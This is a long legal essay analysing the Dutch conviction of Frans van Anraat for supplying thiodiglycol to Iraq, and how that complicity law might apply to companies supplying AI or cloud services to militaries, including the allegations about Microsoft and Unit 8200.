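# The conviction of Frans van Anraat as a precedent for the liability of AI suppliers

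## What van Anraat sold and what the courts decided

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq more than a thousand tons of a chemical that the regime used to make mustard gas. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and his final sentence was sixteen and a half years in prison. The case is relevant to the liability of AI suppliers because van Anraat sold a product with lawful uses, for profit, to a customer who committed crimes with it. He did not build or use a weapon himself.

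### The legal terms

Complicity, also called aiding and abetting, is criminal responsibility for intentionally helping someone else, the principal offender, commit a crime. The principal offenders here were Saddam Hussein, Ali Hassan al-Majid (who headed the ruling Ba'ath Party in northern Iraq) and others in the regime. Article 48 of the Dutch Criminal Code (reproduced by the European Court of Human Rights in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands*, 2010) covers people who deliberately assist in a crime or deliberately provide the opportunity, means or information for it. Van Anraat was convicted of providing opportunity and means.

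"Deliberately" has a wider meaning in Dutch law than in everyday speech. It includes conditional intent (*voorwaardelijk opzet*), which means knowingly accepting a considerable chance that a result will follow. A seller who would rather the result did not happen can still have conditional intent if he saw the chance and went ahead. The International Crimes Database's entry on the appeal judgment, *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, describes conditional intent as the degree of intention that Article 48 requires.

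A precedent is an earlier decision used to argue a later case. The later court must follow a binding precedent, and may follow a persuasive one if it finds the reasoning convincing.

### The trade in thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol (TDG) is an industrial chemical used in textiles, dyes and printing ink. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, used in the final stage of production, so most of the chemistry has already been done for a buyer who has TDG. Mustard gas burns the skin, blisters the lungs and can blind people. Survivors have a higher risk of cancer.

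Van Anraat got to know the Iraqi market in the 1970s, when he worked for engineering companies that were building chemical plants there. He later set up his own trading company in Switzerland. According to the European Court of Human Rights, between April 1984 and August 1988 he bought TDG in the United States and Japan and supplied it to the Iraqi government through companies in various countries. Other suppliers dropped out during 1984, leaving him as Iraq's only source of TDG.

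Accounts of how much van Anraat supplied range from about 1,100 tons to several thousand, partly because some include other chemicals. The Court of Appeal found 1,116 tons proven. The Hague District Court (2010), in a later ruling on his profits, *Rechtbank 's-Gravenhage, 16-12-2010, BR5088*, specified twenty deliveries between mid-1985 and February 1988. An expert in the case had estimated that Iraq imported 3,225 tons of TDG during the 1980s and had attributed 1,400 of them to van Anraat, but the district court used 1,116 tons because the Court of Appeal had found that amount proven.

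Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States. He fled to Iraq while the extradition case was pending and lived there until the regime fell in 2003, when he returned to the Netherlands. Dutch police arrested him in December 2004.

### The criminal proceedings in the Netherlands

Prosecutors charged van Anraat with complicity in genocide for gas attacks on the Kurds of northern Iraq. In case that charge failed, they added an alternative charge of complicity in war crimes for the same attacks. The Dutch War Crimes Act defined war crimes as violations of "the laws and customs of war". They also charged him with complicity in war crimes for gas attacks on Iran.

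On 23 December 2005, the District Court of The Hague acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide for lack of proof about his state of mind, but convicted him on both war crimes charges and sentenced him to fifteen years. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that this was the maximum for complicity in war crimes, and that the judges said of the crimes that "even the maximum sentence cannot do them justice".

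Both sides appealed. On 9 May 2007 the Court of Appeal of The Hague reached the same verdicts but raised the sentence to seventeen years, although the prosecution had asked for fifteen. The judges had calculated the maximum sentence differently. Dutch law capped an accomplice's sentence at fifteen years where the principal offender could receive life, but it allowed courts to go one-third higher, to twenty years, for repeated offences, and van Anraat had committed the offence several times.

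The judges' reasons for the longer term, which the European Court of Human Rights quoted at length, focus on the commercial side of the case. Van Anraat had kept delivering while other suppliers withdrew under international pressure. The judges accepted that he felt no sympathy for the regime's aims and had acted "exclusively in pursuit of large gains", but they did not count this in his favour. They also wanted to deter others, and warned that people and companies that trade internationally in weapons or their raw materials can become involved in the gravest crimes if they are not more vigilant, and will then face prosecution and long prison sentences.

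The conviction covers nine mustard gas attacks by Iraqi forces, which The Hague District Court listed by date and place. Three were in Iraq: Zewa on 5 June 1987, Halabja on 16 March 1988 and Goktapa on 3 May 1988. The other six were in Iran: Khorramshahr and Alut in April 1987, Sardasht and nearby Rash Harmeh on 28 June 1987, Zardeh on 22 July 1988 and Oshnaviyeh on 2 August 1988. Halabja is the best known because the attack there killed thousands of civilians.

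Saddam Hussein never stood trial for Halabja. Iraq hanged him in December 2006 for another crime. The Dutch judges could still convict van Anraat because they established for themselves that the principal offenders had committed the war crimes.

The last Dutch court to hear the case was the Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower court made an error of law or left serious flaws in its reasoning (Zwanenburg and den Dekker, 2010, *Prosecutor v. Frans van Anraat*). It does not re-examine the facts. Van Anraat argued that Dutch courts had no jurisdiction over a war in which the Netherlands took no part, and that "laws and customs of war" was too vague a description of a crime. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 30 June 2009. It held that Dutch courts may try these war crimes no matter who committed them or where, a power called universal jurisdiction. However, it took six months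 off the sentence because the proceedings had lasted too long (International Crimes Database). Van Anraat left prison in 2015.

The Supreme Court upheld the rest of the Court of Appeal's 2007 judgment. The Court of Appeal's reasoning is therefore the source to cite on what an accomplice must do and know, rather than the better-known judgment of 2005.

### The complaint in Strasbourg

Van Anraat then applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. On 6 July 2010 seven judges unanimously declared his application inadmissible.

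In one procedural complaint, van Anraat said the Supreme Court had never answered his argument that Saddam Hussein and al-Majid enjoyed immunity as members of a foreign government, and that this immunity extended to him as their accomplice. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Supreme Court did not have to give a reasoned response because he had first raised the argument at the last possible moment.

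Van Anraat's more important complaint for later cases was that the law had been too unclear to convict him. Article 7 of the Convention forbids punishment for an act that was not a crime at the time and requires the law to define offences clearly. Van Anraat pointed out that the Netherlands had replaced the War Crimes Act in 2003 with a statute that lists war crimes one by one, which he said proved that the old wording need not have been vague. He also argued that the customs of war were uncertain, and that the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol, the treaty that bans poison gas in war, no longer had any force, given the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 and of napalm and other incendiary weapons in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. A businessman in the 1980s, he argued, could not have been expected to realise that his trade was illegal.

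The judges began with the test under Article 7, which is that a law is clear enough if people can work out, with legal advice where necessary, which acts will make them liable. People who carry on a professional activity must take special care in assessing its risks. General wording is a normal way to write a statute, and the legislature decides whether to use it or a list.

The judges then asked whether using mustard gas was already criminal when van Anraat was selling TDG. The Gas Protocol bound Iran, Iraq and the Netherlands, which had all joined it by 1931. The judges also found that the ban had become customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as a legal duty. As evidence they cited the states that had given up their reservations to the Protocol from 1972 onwards, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which reaffirmed the ban, and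 several governments' instructions to their armed forces. During the Iran-Iraq war, United Nations bodies had also repeatedly condemned the use of chemical weapons. Napalm and nuclear weapons fell under separate rules and were irrelevant. Van Anraat could therefore have known the law, and could have taken advice if he was in doubt.

The reasoning is less complete for the attacks inside Iraq. Zwanenburg and den Dekker observe that the relevant Security Council resolutions concerned only the conflict between Iran and Iraq. The Strasbourg judges noted that the Dutch court had treated attacks in the border areas as part of that international war. They added that the 1949 Geneva Conventions protected civilians even in an internal conflict. They also relied on the 1995 *Tadić* ruling, in which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that customary international law banned states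 from gassing their own populations.

All of this concerns how clear the principal offenders' crime was. The Strasbourg judges did not re-examine how much van Anraat had known or how much his deliveries had helped, because they leave evidence and the interpretation of national law to national courts. Their decision supports the view that a professional supplier must find out whether the customer's conduct is criminal, but it gives much weaker support to any particular test of complicity.

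### The victims' claims and the profits

Victims had joined the criminal case to claim damages. The District Court awarded compensation to some of them in 2005. Two years later the Court of Appeal rejected the claims as unsuitable for summary decision, which left the victims to start a civil case.

Seventeen victims sued van Anraat for damages. On 24 April 2013 the District Court of The Hague (Rechtbank 's-Gravenhage, 2013) ordered him to pay sixteen of them €25,000 each for their suffering, with interest, and held him liable for their other losses in an amount to be assessed later. It dismissed the seventeenth claim, by a victim from Iraq, because it was filed too late. The court applied Iraqi law to the Iraqi claimants and Iranian law to the Iranian ones.

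Van Anraat argued that, under Iraqi law, sending aircraft to gas civilians was so much graver a wrong than selling a chemical that it displaced his own responsibility. Iraqi law does have a rule under which one fault can "drown out" another. Haider Ala Hamoudi, the court's expert, gave the example of someone who carelessly digs a hole into which another person pushes a rival. Hamoudi did not think the rule could help a man who sold a key chemical to a regime he knew would use it. The judges agreed and called the sales an indispensable link in the causal chain. The Court of Appeal upheld the award on 7 April 2015 (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2015).

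The Associated Press, in *Dutch court*, called the 2013 compensation ruling largely symbolic for the survivors because van Anraat was in prison and believed to be destitute.

Prosecutors separately sought to confiscate about €1.09 million of his profits. The law in force at the time of the sales allowed The Hague District Court to take only the profit from the proven crimes, so the judges estimated how much TDG had gone into the bombs used in the nine attacks. They counted at least 56 bombs, each containing roughly 103 kilograms of TDG, for a total of 5.77 of the 1,116 tons. The profit on that amount was only €3,493. The appeals court later raised the order to €540,000, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat has to pay back illegally obtained profits*, a notice from the victims' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. These sums go to the state and are not damages, although some summaries of the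 case call them that.

In another Dutch civil case, five Iranian victims sued two companies that had sold Iraq thionyl chloride, a different raw material for mustard gas. Newsday reported that the court ordered one company to pay after it failed to appear, and cleared the other because it had not known what the chemical was for.

### The authority of the judgment

Dutch law has no general rule that courts must follow earlier decisions in other cases. In practice, lower courts follow the Supreme Court, which can annul their judgments if they do not. For example, the Supreme Court had settled the question of universal jurisdiction in 1997, other Dutch rulings had repeated its answer, and van Anraat's challenge failed on the same ground. A Court of Appeal judgment carries less weight than a Supreme Court ruling, but a Dutch court hearing a case against another supplier would probably take it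 seriously.

The criminal judgment's findings of fact had a stronger effect against van Anraat himself. Under Dutch civil procedure, a final criminal judgment is compelling evidence of the facts the court found proven. Rechtbank 's-Gravenhage relied on that rule in 2013, so the victims did not have to prove the sales and the attacks again.

The judgment does not bind courts outside the Netherlands. A foreign court would apply its own law of complicity and could treat the Dutch reasoning as persuasive at most, much as the Strasbourg judges drew on *Tadić* though they had no duty to follow it. In this looser sense, Brehm (2009), writing on the blog Disarmament Insight, called the case an important precedent for people who transfer arms that are likely to be used in atrocities. She thought it was also relevant to sellers of small arms, because the court had not based its finding of war crimes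 solely on the use of a prohibited weapon. The Court of Appeal had also cited the bans on unnecessary suffering and on attacks that strike civilians and combatants indiscriminately, which apply to any weapon.

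## What the courts required: a contribution and knowledge

To convict van Anraat of complicity, the judges had to find that someone else had committed a crime, that his deliveries had contributed to it, and that he had the state of mind Dutch law requires of an accomplice. They had little difficulty finding that a crime had been committed, and most of the argument was about what his deliveries had contributed and what he had known.

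### The crime by the principal offenders

Sluiter and Yau point out in *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes* that using chemical weapons in a populated area is always a war crime. The Dutch judges therefore had to establish only that the nine attacks had happened and that Iraqi forces had used mustard gas in them. When an arms dealer's customer uses the same rifles in lawful combat and in a massacre, a court also has to separate the two. Survivors supplied much of the evidence about the gas attacks. One man in Khorramshahr, whose statement The Hague District Court summarised in its ruling on the profits, heard a muffled explosion, saw white smoke and smelt garlic before he fainted. Doctors told him that mustard gas was the cause.

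### How the deliveries contributed to the attacks

Under Dutch law, an accomplice's help need not be indispensable or even substantial, as long as it promoted the crime or made it easier. The District Court still required a link between the help and the crimes in the indictment. The indictment named particular attacks, so prosecutors had to prove that van Anraat's TDG went into the gas that Iraqi forces dropped in those attacks.

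The difficulty was that Iraq had also bought TDG from other suppliers. The Court of Appeal, in the passage that the European Court of Human Rights reproduced, put van Anraat's share at 38% or more of the TDG that Iraq received from 1980 to 1988. The tonnages in the ruling on the profits give similar shares of about 35% based on the proven deliveries and about 43% based on the expert's higher estimate.

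A share of 38% proves that he was a major supplier, but not that any particular bomb contained his TDG. If Iraq processed each supplier's TDG separately, a bomb picked at random from the decade's production would more likely have contained someone else's, so the share falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The dates closed most of this gap. Other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984, van Anraat's first shipment arrived towards the summer of 1985, and the nine attacks took place in 1987 and 1988. Iraq was using hundreds of tons of gas a year, which ran down its older stocks, and all the new TDG came from him. The Court of Appeal concluded that the regime's continuing use of gas depended on his supplies "to a decisive extent if not totally". The Advocate-General, who gives the Supreme Court independent advice, found this reasoning sound.

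Iraq could still have had some of the older TDG in 1987. In the victims' civil case, Gerechtshof Den Haag accepted that this was possible in theory but thought it very unlikely, because Iraq would hardly have kept buying such quantities from van Anraat if it still had TDG from other suppliers or gas made from it. A state at war might buy to build up a reserve, but van Anraat produced no evidence that Iraq had done so.

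The judges who ruled on the profits took the same view without discussing it. They arrived at €3,493 by counting all the TDG in the bombs as his. If they had counted only 38% of it, the sum would have been about €1,300.

Sluiter and Yau criticise the Court of Appeal for moving between two tests. In places the judges asked, as the District Court had, whether van Anraat's TDG had gone into the bombs used in the attacks. But they based their final conclusion on the importance of his deliveries to Iraq's chemical weapons programme as a whole. Under that looser test, a supplier who keeps a criminal programme going contributes to every crime that results from it, and prosecutors need not trace the goods. Sluiter and Yau are also puzzled that the judges declared, without giving reasons, that international law was no stricter than Dutch law. The international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and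 Rwanda required an accomplice's help to have a substantial effect on the crime.

The criticism is fair, but van Anraat would probably have been convicted under the stricter test too, because he was Iraq's only supplier. The case is also weak authority for the looser test, because the judges did not have to decide whether his importance to the programme was enough on its own. The Court of Appeal had found that Iraq used his TDG in the attacks named in the indictment, according to the Supreme Court's press summary, published in *Supreme Court of The Netherlands* by NJCM, a Dutch association of human rights lawyers.

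### The argument that someone else would have sold it

In 2005 the presiding judge at the District Court, Roel van Rossum, said in open court that van Anraat could not answer the charge by arguing that the attacks "would have happened even without his contribution" (Dawn, *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq*). Suppliers often make a similar argument, that a refusal would have changed nothing because the customer would have bought elsewhere.

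The rejection follows from the low threshold in Dutch law, under which help need only make a crime easier, even if the crime would have succeeded without it. International courts take the same position. If the help had to be indispensable, several suppliers who were all willing to sell could each escape liability by pointing to the others.

Philosophers disagree about whether the law is right. Sluiter and Yau describe two views. John Gardner argues that an accomplice must make a difference to how much wrong there is in the world, while Christopher Kutz argues that complicity can exist without any causal contribution. Kutz gives the example of a guard who deliberately fails to sound the alarm during a burglary, and argues that the guard is complicit because of his attitude to the theft and to his own inaction. Gardner replies, in effect, that it is strange to expect people to attend to outcomes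 that will be no better whatever they do.

Van Anraat's case does little to settle this, because the argument that someone else would have supplied Iraq was also weak on its facts. Iraq had no other supplier left. A supplier with many active competitors could make the argument more convincingly, but a Dutch court would still have to reject it as a matter of law.

### Kouwenhoven and the risk of contributing

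Guus Kouwenhoven was a Dutch businessman who ran logging companies in Liberia and supplied weapons, staff and transport to the forces of its president, Charles Taylor. In 2006 a Dutch court convicted him only of breaking trade sanctions. An appeal court acquitted him of all charges in 2008, but the Supreme Court annulled the acquittal. In 2017 the Court of Appeal of 's-Hertogenbosch sentenced him to nineteen years, chiefly for complicity in war crimes in Liberia and Guinea, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment in December 2018.

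Sluiter and Yau find almost no reasoning about contribution in the 2017 judgment, partly because the defence had not raised the point. The judges found that Kouwenhoven had contributed to acts of war and inferred that he had contributed to war crimes, although soldiers can use rifles lawfully. They did not establish what proportion of Taylor's weapons Kouwenhoven had supplied, and the indictment covered three years of killings, rapes and other crimes without specifying incidents. In van Anraat's case, the judges had the percentage he supplied, a date when the other suppliers stopped, and nine named attacks.

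The judges in 's-Hertogenbosch also relied on conditional intent. Kouwenhoven knew how violent Taylor's regime was, and by arming it he knowingly accepted the risk of war crimes, including rape and looting by men carrying the weapons he supplied. *The “Kouwenhoven” Case* (2021), a law report, lists among the issues the risk of doing business with a government engaged in international crimes. Sluiter and Yau worry about combining conditional intent with a loose test of contribution. If the prosecution need only show that the goods might have helped and that the seller accepted this possibility, both requirements rest on the same risk.

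Sluiter and Yau would allow risk to replace a proven contribution only as a fallback, in cases of mass atrocity where tracing the goods is impossible, and only if the court says so openly. They would have judges consider whether the help could have made a difference, how likely a lawful use was, whether the help went directly to the principal offender, and how important it was compared with help from others. Nearly all of these factors would count against van Anraat. A bank that had lent him money might escape liability because its help was too remote, even if it had known about the gas.

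### What van Anraat knew

The courts found that van Anraat had actual knowledge. According to the summary published by NJCM, he knew from 1986 at the latest that Iraq was making mustard gas from his TDG and would use it in the war with Iran. The International Crimes Database adds that he knew Iraq had already used such gas, and was therefore well aware that "in the ordinary course of events" it would use more. This is a stronger finding than conditional intent, which would have been enough under Article 48. The courts did not have to decide whether a TDG seller who merely accepted a considerable chance of gas attacks would also have been guilty of complicity in war crimes.

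Van Anraat delivered about 197 tons in 1985. He delivered the other 919 tons or so, more than 80% of the proven total, from 1986 on, when he certainly knew.

The most telling evidence was that he concealed where the TDG was going. Even a trader who hid the destination only to get round export controls would have had reason to ask why an ink chemical was controlled. The customer was also a government at war, and its use of gas was public. The UN Secretary-General announced in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and in February 1986 the Security Council deplored their use in the conflict. The withdrawal of the other suppliers was a further warning.

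The court's expert, named in the civil judgment as Wolterbeek, reported that investigators had found no factory in Iraq equipped to make printing ink or textile dye. This finding is better evidence of what Iraq did with the TDG than of what van Anraat knew. It still counts against him because he had worked on Iraqi chemical plants and was better placed than most exporters to know what local industry could use.

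The last proven delivery was in February 1988, a few weeks before the gassing of Halabja in March, although the charges covered the period up to August. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reported that van Anraat went on supplying after the attack, which would be damning, but the court findings do not support this. The case for his knowledge rests on the earlier evidence.

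In the civil appeal, Van Anraat again argued that TDG was a common industrial material, that he already sold yarn to Iraq and had no reason to doubt that the TDG was for textiles, and that he dealt with the Ministry of Oil and not the Ministry of War. He also said he had no specialist knowledge of chemistry, and that few people knew TDG could be used for mustard gas. Gerechtshof Den Haag answered that all of this could be true and he could still have known what the TDG was for. Van Anraat gave no example of an Iraqi factory that used TDG for dyes, and did not explain why he hid the destination. But the civil judges relied heavily on the criminal court's findings, so their answer is not independent proof of his knowledge.

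### The acquittal on complicity in genocide

Genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. A gas attack on a Kurdish town could therefore be a war crime, and also genocide if it was part of a plan to destroy the Kurds in whole or in part. Van Anraat's knowledge of the gas did not prove that he knew of such a plan.

The District Court found that the Iraqi regime had intended to destroy part of the Kurdish population. It accepted that some attacks partly served a military purpose, but held that the violence went far beyond that. Following the Yugoslavia tribunal, it required proof that the accomplice knew of this intention. According to the International Crimes Database, the court acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew, when he made the deliveries, that he was contributing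 to attacks aimed at destroying the Kurds.

The Court of Appeal reached the same result, but on grounds that "differed significantly", according to Van der Wilt's *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal* (2008). It noted that international law was still developing on whether an accomplice to genocide needs full knowledge, while Article 48 required only conditional intent. It declined to choose between the two standards because the evidence did not establish even conditional intent. It was also more cautious than the District Court about the regime, finding strong indications of genocidal intent among the Iraqi leaders but not adopting the lower court's conclusion.

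The headline of Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007) makes it sound as if the acquittal resulted from the disagreement about the regime. According to the database, it resulted from the failure to prove van Anraat's own state of mind. A supplier can therefore know enough to be an accomplice to one of a customer's crimes but not to another, even when the customer uses the same goods for both.

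### Knowledge or purpose

Under the knowledge standard, an accomplice need only know that the help assists a crime. The purpose standard is stricter and appears in Article 25(3)(c) of the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which covers people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Some ICC judges have required a smaller contribution for this reason. In the *Bemba* case, trial judges held that help need not be substantial, partly because the statute already requires more than the usual state of mind.

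Van Anraat would probably not have been convicted under the purpose standard if it requires the accomplice to want the crime to happen, because the Court of Appeal found that he acted only for money. A prosecutor could reply that money was his motive, but that he chose to earn it by supplying a gas programme. On this reading, a person who deliberately provides the means for a crime has the purpose of facilitating it, whatever he hopes to gain. This argument has some force against van Anraat, who hid the destination of his goods and whose repeat orders depended on Iraq using up the gas. But it would make the purpose standard little stricter than the knowledge standard.

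American courts have applied a purpose standard to sales of the same chemical. Kurdish victims sued Alcolac, a manufacturer whose TDG had reached Iraq, for aiding the gas attacks. In *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim because the victims had not adequately alleged that the company sold TDG for the purpose of facilitating the attacks. The case was civil, and Alcolac was further from the regime than van Anraat was, but it shows how much can depend on the choice of standard.

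### Neutral business assistance

Lawyers use the term neutral business assistance for an ordinary commercial sale or service that happens to help a customer commit a crime. They disagree about whether such help needs its own rule. Some argue that the usual tests of contribution and knowledge are enough, and that a seller who knows he is supplying a crime deserves no special protection because the sale was commercial. Others fear that low thresholds will make traders liable for whatever their customers do and discourage useful trade. This fear is strongest where conditional intent is enough for liability, since almost any seller of a dangerous product accepts some chance of misuse.

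Germany's Federal Court of Justice has adopted a compromise under which a seller who knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime is punishable as an accomplice. A seller who merely thinks misuse possible is normally not punishable, unless the risk is so high that selling amounts to siding with a customer plainly inclined to crime. This rule would help Van Anraat little, given the courts' findings on his knowledge and on the lack of any lawful use for TDG in Iraq. Kouwenhoven, whose conviction rested on conditional intent, would have a stronger argument under it.

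The legal scholar Nikola Hajdin proposes weighing the harm of a sale against its social benefit. This fits the intuition that selling bread to an army differs from selling it poison, even if both sellers know of the army's crimes. A court would easily convict van Anraat if it weighed only his shipments to Iraq, which had no identifiable benefit, but it might hesitate if it weighed the general trade in TDG, which has real benefits for makers of ink and textiles. Judges in criminal cases would also have to put a value on commerce, and sellers would have to predict that value before they sell.

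The Dutch courts applied the ordinary rules on complicity to van Anraat and made no exception for business.

### The Zyklon B and Lafarge cases

The closest earlier case concerns Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide that the SS used to murder prisoners in Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm had distributed the gas, along with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The court's legal adviser told its members they had to be sure that the SS had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it would be used to kill people. The Dutch courts examined essentially the same three elements sixty years later. The British court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death. It acquitted Drosihn after the adviser had questioned whether a man in his position could have influenced or prevented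 the deliveries.

The supplier's knowledge was harder to infer from the product in Hamburg than in The Hague, because the camps also used Zyklon B against lice. But the gas was ready to use, while Iraq still had to turn TDG into a weapon. The Hamburg court gave no written reasons, which limits the case's value as a precedent on exactly what a supplier must know.

The Lafarge case is more recent but less similar to van Anraat's. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the French cement company of financing terrorism. Lafarge had kept its factory in Syria running by paying armed groups, including Islamic State. The court did not convict it of complicity in war crimes. French law punishes anyone who provides money knowing that it is meant for terrorism, whether or not an attack follows. Prosecutors therefore did not need to link the payments to particular attacks in the way Dutch prosecutors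 had linked TDG to nine bombings.

A ruling in a separate French investigation of Lafarge, for complicity in crimes against humanity, is closer to van Anraat's case. In 2021 France's highest court held that an accomplice need only know that the principal offenders are committing or will commit such crimes and that the help facilitates them. It added that this applies even when a company acts to keep its business going.

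## Supplying AI to a known customer who commits crimes

Few writers on AI, if any, cite van Anraat. Lawyers and campaigners who want to hold AI suppliers responsible for a customer's crimes rely on the same law of complicity but take it from other cases.

### Where van Anraat's name comes up

In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the notes for a University of Cambridge course, Chiodo (2026) asks whether people who only design an algorithm are accountable for what others do with it. His students usually answer that only the users are. He replies with two examples other than van Anraat.

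The first example is James Mitchell and John Jessen, psychologists who designed interrogation methods for the CIA under a contract worth $180 million. Two former prisoners and the estate of a third sued them for aiding and abetting torture. In July 2017 a judge allowed the case to go to trial, and the psychologists settled a month later. Like van Anraat, they had a single known customer, but a list of interrogation techniques is an algorithm only in a loose sense, and the settlement set no legal precedent.

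Chiodo's second example is the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties on companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, even if they never use the systems themselves. These duties are regulatory and have nothing to do with complicity. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Van Anraat's case comes up in a related dispute over whether Dutch ministers were complicit in Israeli war crimes because they allowed exports of F-35 fighter parts. *Are Dutch government officials complicit in war crimes committed by Israel* uses his case to suggest that an accomplice to war crimes need not have contributed to the specific offences. This is a generous reading of the case, because the judges never had to decide that point.

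### What an AI supplier would have to know

The closest parallel to van Anraat is a company that sells AI or cloud computing to an army or a state agency, because such a company knows who its customer is. Proving that the company contributed to the crime is unlikely to be the main obstacle to liability, since international tribunals have counted help given far from the crime in both distance and time. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) infers that the developer of a weapon system could be responsible for its unlawful use even if the developer had no part in deploying it.

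Coco expects the knowledge requirement to be harder to meet, because AI systems are complex and can behave unpredictably. How much this helps a supplier depends on the kind of crime. In one of his examples, a general deploys an autonomous weapon that mistakes a school for an enemy compound. A supplier could plausibly say it did not foresee the mistake. In another, an intelligence officer oversees the development of a tool that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government uses the results to round up members of the group. Here the software does what the customer wants, so its unpredictability is much less of an excuse. Van Anraat's case resembles the second example, since Iraq bought the TDG to make mustard gas and the gas worked as intended.

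The intelligence officer saw that the tool could be misused but did not necessarily want anyone to be persecuted. Coco concludes that the officer's liability for aiding and abetting would depend on whether the court applied the knowledge standard or the ICC's purpose standard.

Prosecutors could also use Article 25(3)(d) of the ICC's statute, which covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, if the contributor either aims to further the group's criminal activity or knows that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco gives the example of a technology supplier who provides or maintains an AI system while aware that the client intends to use it for crime. Van Anraat would probably have avoided liability under the purpose standard, but he might well have been guilty under this provision because he knew what the regime was doing with his TDG.

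To use this provision, prosecutors would have to identify a group of people who shared a criminal purpose, and an army does not become such a group merely because some of its soldiers commit crimes. Coco also suggests that a supplier who aims to further the group's criminal activity need not know which specific crime will result. He cites a dissenting judge and an academic commentary for this, so the point is not settled.

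### Katanga and developers who "should have known"

In 2014, the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, under Article 25(3)(d) over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Prosecutors had charged him as a principal offender, but the judges convicted him as an accessory who had supplied weapons and support to the attackers. They acquitted him of rape and sexual slavery during the attack. Like van Anraat, he was convicted of helping with only some of the principal offenders' alleged crimes.

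Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, apply this judgment to software that recommends targets, such as Lavender, an Israeli system that lists suspected militants. According to press reports they cite, the army used Lavender widely despite an error rate of about 10%, and analysts often spent twenty seconds on each name. Scharf and Bazzy argue that blaming the analysts alone would miss the people who built the system and approved such brief checks. They compare the software to Katanga, who did not pull the trigger but made the attack possible, and they would hold programmers and procurement officers liable as accessories alongside operators and commanders.

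Scharf and Bazzy's article is less clear about what these people must have known. In places it describes developers who know that a system carries a substantial risk of unlawful harm and go ahead anyway, which is close to conditional intent, the minimum under Dutch law. Elsewhere it extends liability to people who "knew or should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. A person who should have known may never have thought about the risk. That is negligence, which is less than Dutch law requires of an accomplice and even further from the actual knowledge that the courts found van Anraat had.

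*Katanga* does not support this lower standard. By Scharf and Bazzy's own account, Katanga contributed knowingly, and Article 25(3)(d) requires either knowledge or the aim of furthering the crime. The ICC's statute does use the phrase "should have known" in its rule on military commanders, but a commander has authority over his troops and a duty to control them, whereas a supplier usually has no such authority over a customer.

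Scharf and Bazzy want a broad rule so that developers cannot protect themselves by not learning the details of their own systems. Conditional intent already deals with much of this problem, because a developer who suspects a considerable chance of crime and chooses not to ask can still be said to have accepted that chance. The lower standard would also cover a developer who honestly suspected nothing, and convicting that person of complicity in war crimes is much harder to justify.

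### The warning to Microsoft

On 2 December 2025 seven organisations wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, warning that the company and its officers could be liable for aiding and abetting Israeli crimes in Gaza (Abolitionist Law Center, *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations*, 2025). The senders included the Abolitionist Law Center, the Global Legal Action Network and the Dutch research group SOMO (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Microsoft's Aiding of Israel's Genocide Against Palestinians*, 2025).

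The factual allegations come mostly from investigations by *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and other outlets, which relied on leaked documents and unnamed intelligence sources. The most detailed allegations are about Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The groups allege that Microsoft agreed in 2021 to help the unit store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, and that Microsoft engineers built a separate area for the unit within Azure, the company's cloud platform. By July 2025 the stored military data allegedly totalled 11,500 terabytes, or about 200 million hours of audio. After October 2023, according to the groups, Israeli forces used this archive alongside AI tools to choose bombing targets in Gaza, and checked calls made near planned strikes to see who was there.

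The groups also allege that Microsoft supplied dozens of other military units. One of them, the air force's Ofek unit, manages a database of potential targets and allegedly received communications and messaging services. The army's use of Microsoft's AI products was reportedly 64 times higher in March 2024 than in September 2023. These products included OpenAI's GPT-4, which the army obtained through Azure.

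The groups base their legal argument on the Zyklon B case and on *Furundžija*, a 1998 judgment in which the Yugoslavia tribunal held that aiding and abetting requires help that has a substantial effect on the crime and knowledge that this help assists the crime. They also cite *Doe v. Cisco*, a 2023 ruling in which an American appeals court allowed members of the Falun Gong movement to sue Cisco over surveillance technology supplied to China. The groups rely on the knowledge standard throughout, but they also warn Microsoft's officers that they could be prosecuted at the ICC, where the purpose standard applies to aiding and abetting.

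In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. On 25 September, about seven weeks after the main reports on Unit 8200, it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of them and was disabling some of the services involved. In a later statement to shareholders, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*, the company said that some of the Israeli defence ministry's use of cloud storage and AI had broken its terms of service, and that it wanted to ensure its services were not used for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft thereby conceded that its customer had breached its contract, but not that Microsoft had helped anyone commit a crime.

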